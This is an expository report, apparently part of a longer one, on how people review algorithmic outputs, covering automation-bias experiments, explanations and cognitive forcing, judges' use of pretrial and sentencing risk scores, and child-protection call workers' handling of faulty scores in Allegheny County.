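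### Why explanations raise agreement

A system can usually produce reasons for a wrong output as easily as for a right one. If the explanation "two employers in the payroll data" appears beside both correct and incorrect flags, it makes both look more credible. The caseworker may then doubt fewer of the correct flags, which is useful, without doubting more of the incorrect ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Participants followed about 75% of the correct advice when they saw written explanations, compared with 70% when they didn't. They overrode roughly four in ten pieces of wrong advice either way. These figures imply that accuracy rose by three or four percentage points with explanations, mainly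 because most of the advice was right.

Some participants also saw two separate conclusions from the system, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen cases in which agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. Seeing the two conflict did not change their decisions. An agency that tells caseworkers that two separate checks support a flag may make them more confident in the flag even when it is no more likely to be right.

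Explanations can help reviewers catch errors if they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A list of identical wages from two employers on identical dates would let the caseworker find the double counting in seconds. With only a statement that "employment data" contributed 60% of the risk score, she would have to work through the claim herself.

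Asking staff whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether it works. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at them. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they felt.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested explanations on 92 radiologists in two studies. The radiologists graded both breasts in 15 mammography examinations, with 8 of the 30 AI suggestions deliberately wrong. In the first study, some radiologists received only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and some had the heatmap and a list of relevant attributes. The suggestions strongly influenced decisions in every group. The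 researchers note that when a suggestion is wrong, a heatmap may direct attention to the wrong part of the image, and that the mere presence of sophisticated information can make a suggestion seem sound.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experienced workers might seem to need explanations less, because they can recognise a bad output themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

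| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly: wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the comparison is with right suggestions, not unaided reading. Part of the gap could exist because right suggestions helped the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to a working product.

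A team led by Yan Chen had ten readers examine a set of mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read alone. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less. But they did better with the tool on normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The tool attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them.

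When the software flags a claimant because an employer changed its name, it raises a false alarm, the kind of error that experienced readers resisted best in the brain scan study. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated a finding. If caseworkers behave similarly, an agency should give difficult flags to its most experienced staff. That would not reduce errors in the claims the software passes, which correspond to the missed cancers.

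### Forced reflection, warnings and training

Reviewers may accept outputs because checking takes effort, and designers can respond by making acceptance harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs in an experiment with 199 people. Such designs may, for example, make people wait for an output or commit to their own answer before they see it. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. Those in the forcing groups followed wrong advice less often than those who received simple explanations.

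*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice. Whether such designs improve reviews depends on how often the software is wrong, as it does when Ines's manager tells her to be more critical.

The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among those who enjoy such thinking less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Caseworkers with sixty flags a day would probably look for ways to avoid using them.

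There is little evidence that general warnings work. In their second study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, and showed others no video. Even those who had just watched a video about its pitfalls continued to follow wrong suggestions. The professionals in Gaudeul's study likewise followed the discriminatory algorithm as often as the fair one, despite a warning.

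Sterz and colleagues recommend more specific training, on a system's known errors, but none of these experiments tested it. Dratsch's radiologists had nearly the opposite, because their ten practice cases contained only correct suggestions. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch proposes teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tried none of these. The best evidence for teaching comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose successful intervention gave people a procedure for using what they knew rather than a reason to be suspicious.

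### People with only one option

Experimenters have paid less attention to authority than to explanations. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone met a critical situation, such as bad weather, ten times, and each time participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI disabled the ones it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one.

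In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more options. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had known less about the situation, although every group had seen the same videos and sensor readings. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so having two options was enough to make people feel more responsible.

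Participants with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI never disabled the correct action. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people with one option would notice an AI's mistake. Across all four groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejection was a pseudo-option that could not save the drone. Similarly, a caseworker whose cleared flags return overnight has little reason to keep clearing them.

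No one could have prevented the final crash, but people who had several options felt more responsible for it. An agency could exploit this by adding choices that make caseworkers feel accountable without letting them correct anything. Asking staff whether they feel responsible is therefore a poor way to check whether they have authority.

People with real power to intervene do not always use it well. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. More authority would not have helped those monitors unless they also became better at recognising bad recommendations.

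There is less evidence on pressure at work. Lee and colleagues mention laboratory participants who anchored on an AI's output under time pressure. They also mention a 2026 study by Jolly and colleagues that links algorithms that restrict people's autonomy to unethical behaviour and a tendency to disclaim responsibility. None of the experiments described here varied the penalty for a wrong override, so they do not test McLaughlin and Spiess's account of reviewers who fear blame.

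One form of cognitive forcing requires people to give reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. An experiment could test whether requiring reasons only for rejections has the opposite effect, by asking one group to justify every decision and another to justify only its rejections.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

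The average combines cases where people alone were better than the AI, in which the combination beat both by 0.46, with cases where the AI was better, in which the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so when the AI was better, people on average made its results worse.

Three tasks in one of the experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI. Two of them show the contrast.

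| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong in 27 of every 100 cases and people using it were wrong in 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors. In the hotel task, the AI was also wrong in 27 of every 100 cases, but people using it were wrong in 31, so they changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain the pattern.

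Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and found the same overall pattern with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides no direct evidence about many fraud scores.

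The two analyses' findings on explanations seem to conflict. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. Mishra's car prices suggest how this could happen without better oversight. If an AI is more accurate than its user, anything that makes the user accept more of its advice will tend to improve the user's results, even if the user catches no more of its errors. The 2026 finding is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

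The right comparison depends on what an agency promises. If it gives software to caseworkers who used to decide alone, it should compare their decisions with those they made before. If it tells claimants that a person will correct the software, it should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own. The reviewed decisions could be better than the caseworkers' earlier ones but no better than the software's.

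In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though this finding too is exploratory. For example, software could find discrepancies and caseworkers could telephone employers about them.

### Which remedies have evidence

| Remedy | Main obstacle | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments, with another person settling disagreements | Automation bias | Promising; judging first without a tie-breaker is not enough |
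| Forced reflection | Automation bias | Mixed; people also reject more good advice |
| Telling reviewers what data the system uses | Limited understanding | Good in forecasting |
| General warnings about AI | Limited understanding and automation bias | Little effect on radiologists |
| Reasons that are quick to check | Limited information | Good where checking is easier than doing the task |
| Other explanations and confidence scores | Limited information and understanding | Little sign that people catch more errors |
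| More options to choose from | Limited authority | People feel more responsible; no evidence that they correct more errors |

The best-supported remedies give the reviewer something specific to do, such as comparing two dates or adjusting for a fact the software lacks. They also depend on someone knowing in advance what kind of error to expect. A list of wages and dates exposes double counting, but it would not help a caseworker notice that a claimant's file contains another person's payroll record. For errors that nobody has foreseen, the agency relies on the reviewer to suspect that something is wrong, and explanations and warnings have done little to help reviewers do that.

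The largest gap concerns authority, because Faas and colleagues varied how many actions people could select, but not whether selecting one would correct an AI's mistake. Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups of caseworkers the same flawed flags and the same access to records, but letting only one group's corrections take effect without a manager's approval. They would then count how many errors each group investigated.

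## Court records: how judges use and override risk scores

Experiments have hardly tested the effect of reviewers' authority, but court records offer some evidence. American judges are allowed to override risk scores, so their bad overrides must result from the facts they had, their preferences or their fear of the consequences, not from a lack of formal authority. The records also cover real decisions to release defendants or keep them in jail.

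A pretrial score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A sentencing score usually estimates the chance of a new arrest or conviction over several years. Most scores come from weighted checklists. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 American counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors, with weights derived from 750,000 past cases. Someone still has to choose which scores should lead to a recommendation of release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) therefore separates the prediction from the recommendation that an authority attaches to it.

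### Outcomes that nobody can observe

When a judge goes against the algorithm's advice, court records can reveal a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention, because they show whether a released defendant came back for trial but not whether a jailed one would have.

Court records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they can't show whether a judge's overrides were useful. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80, of whom 8 (10%) miss court or face a new arrest, and jails the other 20. If those 20 were no different from the rest, 2 of them would have missed court or been arrested, and her overrides achieved little. If she had spotted risks the algorithm missed and 10 of the 20 would have missed court or been arrested, the rate for all 100 would have been 18%, and her overrides were valuable.

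### A recommendation in Kentucky

In June 2011, a new state policy in Kentucky required judges to consider the predictions of pretrial misconduct they already received. It also recommended that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, though they could still do so. A defendant with money bail stays in jail until someone pays the required sum.

A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Perhaps they had seen released defendants miss court and lost confidence in the scores, as Dietvorst's participants did after watching a model make errors. They may also have complied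 at first only because the policy was new. Release rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In an earlier study of the same reform, Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The Intercept describes this pattern among people with moderate scores. Lee and colleagues write that judges' discretion amplified the racial disparity in detention.

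A judge might answer that those files contained warning signs that the score left out. This is hard to test because many of the defendants stayed in jail, so we don't know what they would have done if released. But the decisions themselves clearly show unequal treatment, with Black defendants benefiting less from the same recommendation.

Albright's 2025 paper examines the effect of the recommendation alone. It uses high-risk defendants, who never received the lenient recommendation, to measure how bail decisions were changing for other reasons. Compared with them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 50% more likely to avoid money bail after June 2011. But the policy also required judges to look at the risk predictions, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase could have come from the predictions.

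To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The risk level changes there but the recommendation does not, so any jump in bail decisions shows that judges are using the level. Before the reform, they appeared to use it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

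A second check covered defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no recorded risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge needs little help from software to see that such defendants are low risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation shields judges from blame. If a judge releases someone as the policy recommends and that person commits a crime, some of the criticism falls on whoever designed the recommendation. This fits the model in which departing from advice has a downside for the decision-maker, but Albright only infers the motive from the judges' decisions. The results count against the idea that the recommendation merely gave judges new information about risk. They don't show that avoiding blame was the only motive, because judges who simply treat the recommended option as the normal one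 would behave in the same way.

Judges' decisions around elections are further evidence about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges' understanding of the software presumably stayed the same over those weeks, but a release that ended up in the news would have hurt them more just before the vote.

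Judges can also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, where officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Errors in either direction affected the sentences that judges imposed. A recommendation can therefore change a sentence even when it contains no valid information about the defendant.

### Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia

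In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. It predicts whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The state wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so its sentencing commission set a cut-off to identify the lowest-scoring 25%. If a defendant scores below the cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends "alternative punishment".

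Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so any sharp difference in their sentences is probably an effect of it. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the recommendation, but they diverted fewer than half of the defendants who were recommended for diversion.

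Overall, the use of jail and prison for these offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. If the score had helped judges choose whom to lock up, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it fell.

They also found that judges' departures from the score favored younger defendants. Among people with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. This held both for people recommended for diversion, 44% of whom received it, and for people without a recommendation, 16% of whom did. The difference is large, particularly relative to the second group's 16% rate.

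These overrides spared young defendants, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the grounds that young people are less culpable and many will grow out of crime. But youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the overrides look like mistakes if judged by risk alone. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people than towards others with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges were pursuing aims that conflict with sentencing by risk, rather than simply misjudging risk.

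After the risk score was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, so judges' discretion protected young people from most of the score's effect. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for youth. Whether the judges' overrides were an improvement depends on how one weighs lower overall incarceration against harsher sentences for youth.

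Judges could still divert defendants who weren't recommended for diversion, but they were about 3 percentage points less likely to do so for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The 2019 paper found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide. But in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores.

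Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges knew something about risk that the score missed. They built their own, more flexible risk measure and found that it did not predict when judges would depart from the official score. The test is limited because their measure used recorded facts such as age, offence and criminal history. It would not detect a judge who had learned in court that a defendant had just entered treatment. Also, most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, often with a negotiated sentence, so some of the apparent overrides by judges began as a prosecutor's offer.

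Virginia also has a score for people convicted of sex offences, which can only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, but average sentences fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency. Many judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A judge can later point to a low score to defend a lenient sentence, and Kentucky's recommendation may have served a similar purpose.

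### Comparing judges with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to measure whether overrides make decisions more accurate. They studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for defendants with the highest risk score for new arrests, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

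A judge who releases few people may have a low misconduct rate just because she is strict. To separate strictness from skill, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

1. Take a judge who releases 80% of defendants. Rank all defendants by risk score and find the cut-off that 80% of them fall below. The algorithm would release these people if it were exactly as lenient as she is.
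2. Estimate how many of them would miss court or face a new arrest if all of them went free. Some were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. But the court's rota assigns cases almost at random, which means that judges see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone below the cut-off. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those she released, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%.
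3. Subtract this estimate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive result means that her overrides made her decisions less accurate than the algorithm's.
4. Repeat the comparison for every judge, and correct for chance, since some judges handled few cases.

For example, the algorithm recommended releasing about 84.5% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for that group is 13.8%. If a judge released the same share and 17% of those she released committed misconduct, her rate would be 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's. The difference would be zero if she ranked defendants as the algorithm did and only preferred a different release rate.

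By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because performance in the first half of a judge's cases helped predict performance in the second half.

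Override rates did not distinguish the better judges from the others, and neither did experience, political party, gender, race or a law degree. Only a past career in law enforcement made a statistically significant difference, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

That group contains every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably includes some who were slightly worse. The comparison is therefore between judges who very likely did worse than the algorithm and everyone else.

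### Judges' private information

Both groups treated the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. To test whether they used other facts differently, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The model turns a judge's habits into a fixed rule, which might, for example, favor jailing people who are on probation. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the judges had always followed their own rule.

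The rules describing each group's usual practice performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. Departing from those rules improved the better judges' results but hurt the worse judges' results. The worse judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm. Their usual practice accounted for only 0.7 points of that increase, and their departures from it accounted for the rest.

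The records show that in some of these departures, the worse judges had the relevant information but gave it the wrong weight. They were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a good predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people for whom an official had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although those factors did predict misconduct.

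They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Release then depends on what the defendant can pay, and the report the judge receives contains nothing about his finances. The better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, contact bans or supervision. Treatment or supervision might itself prevent misconduct, so a judge could score well on the measure of skill because she changed how defendants behave, not because she predicted it well.

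The clearest evidence of bias comes from how judges ruled after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that defendant. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. They fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges, while the better judges showed no detectable change. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for white defendants.

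The other defendants had not become more dangerous in those few days. The misconduct rate among those released barely changed, although that estimate is too imprecise to prove much. Researchers can observe the change in judges' decisions without knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

It is less certain what the better judges knew. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. But when the researchers added private information from the risk reports to their model of the judges' habits, it explained almost none of the better judges' advantage. Other private information is the most plausible explanation for the rest, since the judges used the algorithm's inputs so similarly, but nobody has identified which facts made the difference.

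### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, by giving judges the scores in a randomly chosen set of cases and withholding them in the rest. Any difference in the judges' decisions between the two groups must therefore come from the scores or from chance.

According to Lee and colleagues, providing the assessment in the trial had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on how arrestees behaved afterwards. This is evidence against wholesale deference to the score, which would have changed judges' decisions considerably unless they already agreed with most of its recommendations.

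A score can have a small average effect and still change decisions in individual cases. In Virginia, the score did not change the overall use of incarceration but shifted it from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants. Randomisation can establish whether a score changed the number of people in jail. But even in a randomised study, nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released, so judging whether the right people were jailed still requires assumptions about each of them.

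The Dane County and Kentucky results are compatible because the two places changed different things. Kentucky's judges already had predictions, and the reform added an official recommendation backed by state policy. The Dane County experiment varied whether the judge received the assessment at all.

### Other aims and missing outcomes

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overstated judges' prediction errors, because judges' reluctance to jail young people probably affects bail as well as sentencing. If so, some of the judges who did worse than the algorithm may have been lenient toward young defendants rather than bad at predicting risk.

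Angelova and colleagues have a partial answer. In the city they studied, the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas sentencing judges may also consider culpability. The researchers repeated their analysis within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so leniency towards the young cannot account for most of the result. A preference for preventing serious crimes cannot account for most of it either, because 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society.

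A wish to treat races more equally is also a poor explanation. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer. These checks do not rule out every other motive, since a judge might, for example, release a parent because of the children at home. She would still be doing badly at the task the law gives her, but not necessarily because she misread the risk.

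The missing outcomes are a more serious problem. If the researchers assume nothing about how many jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The 90% figure therefore depends on the near-random assignment of cases and on extending the line correctly. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

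The claim that most judges did worse than chance is weaker. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if all of them had gone free. Among the 83% who went free, the rate was 15.9%. These figures imply that the people in jail would have had a rate of only about 9%, so the judges would have been jailing safer people than they released. That is possible, particularly where money bail keeps poor defendants in jail whatever their risk. But the 14.7% figure has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would move the implied rate by about six points. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

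Releasing everyone would raise the number of defendants who commit misconduct from about 13 to about 15 in every 100. The misconduct rate among released people would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, but more people would be free.

The strongest findings are about how judges decide, because the courts record every decision. Official recommendations changed bail in Kentucky and sentences in Virginia, judges treated Black and white defendants with similar scores differently, and a violent case made some judges harsher towards unrelated people. The finding that most judges in one city made less accurate decisions than its algorithm is fairly strong, but depends on more assumptions. Blame and private information are plausible explanations, inferred from the pattern of decisions.

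These bail judges had full authority to override the algorithm but very little opportunity to investigate. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, the judge typically asked him no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Most of the information the judges had that the algorithm did not use therefore came from the report, and it was much less than a caseworker can learn by phoning an employer. The researchers did not vary the time or facts available to the judges, so some of the 90% might have made better overrides if they could have asked the defendant a few questions first.

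## Agency records: child protection and unemployment services

The bail judges could override the algorithm but had almost no time to ask questions. Call workers at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could also override an algorithm's score, and they had the caller's account and the family's records. For a time, the county's software showed them some wrong scores, so researchers could compare how they treated wrong and correct ones. Clerks in Poland's employment offices could also change a computer's decision but hardly ever did.

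### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, a call worker recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. State law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those alleging sexual abuse. The county can decide whether to investigate the rest, most of which concern neglect, and has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for these reports since August 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

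The first version estimated each child's chance of being in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and of being reported again within two years if it did not. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest. A foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but the county could still close the report without investigating if a supervisor explicitly approved.

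*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers gathered information and made their recommendation before running the tool. In Agudo's experiment, people who judged in this order were more accurate than those who saw a wrong rating first, although some gave up a correct answer after seeing the rating. The call workers could also search the county's records, whereas Agudo's participants had only a few testimonies to read.

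The fault was that some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a parent with several earlier cases as if they had none. The county later recalculated the scores, which let researchers compare the score a worker saw with the one she should have seen. Most of the recalculated scores were the same as the originals or close to them.

### How call workers treated wrong scores

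De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months in which workers saw a score and had a choice. They first checked that workers were using the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but changed which ones it investigated. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

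If workers had followed only the displayed score, they would have treated reports with the same score alike, whether or not the score was correct.

| What the worker saw | Accuracy of the output | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All flags, right and wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Wrong | 57% |

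Workers investigated high-risk families about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Besides the score, the call workers knew what the reporter had said, which the tool did not use, and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. The tool displayed neither the reasons for a score nor the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the data might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the county's records.

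Workers could correct the software's errors in individual cases without suspecting that it had a fault. A worker who opened the file and found three earlier cases had a reason to recommend an investigation, whatever the score was. The warehouse worker's caseworker might catch an error in the same way if she routinely read the payslips before looking at the flag.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalyzed the data more cautiously in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They also noted that the fault did not occur at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed from others in ways the correct score does not capture.

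That does seem to have been true of the scores that were too low. Reports with these scores had about 70% higher odds of being investigated than correctly scored reports with the same true score. Once investigated, they had nearly three times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. So when workers seemed to be detecting a faulty score, they were probably partly recognizing that the family was at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. Either way, workers avoided errors of omission by using other information.

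The evidence about wrong flags is much weaker, because the 2022 analysis contained only 41 of them. If the 57% in the earlier paper comes from a similar number, its margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points, and the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 compared with similar reports without one, although this result did not meet their strict threshold for statistical significance. Investigations after a wrong flag also led to services less often.

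Both findings about flags can be true, because workers may have followed wrong flags less often than right ones and still investigated some families they would have left alone without a flag. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag but not to accept one, which may have discouraged them from rejecting wrong flags. The records cannot separate that effect from the influence of the word "mandatory".

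Workers' skill at correcting errors may not last, because in an office with high turnover, the people who learned the job without the tool eventually leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior call workers in Allegheny recommended investigation more often than junior ones who saw the same score, and that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely. This could mean that newer staff depend more on the tool, as Bainbridge would have predicted, or that senior staff are more cautious.

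### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues first reported that if the tool had decided alone, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when workers decided with the tool's help. The county then told them that their data contained errors, including several identifiers for the same child. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

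The main result held in the second analysis, but the tool alone went from being 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it to 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

The rule they tested was to investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, which would have meant investigating 58% of the children, more than the workers chose. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by limiting the tool to the same number of reports as the workers selected. They compared reports involving at least one Black child with all other reports.

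| Analysis | Who decides | Black children | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Tool alone, same number of investigations | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |

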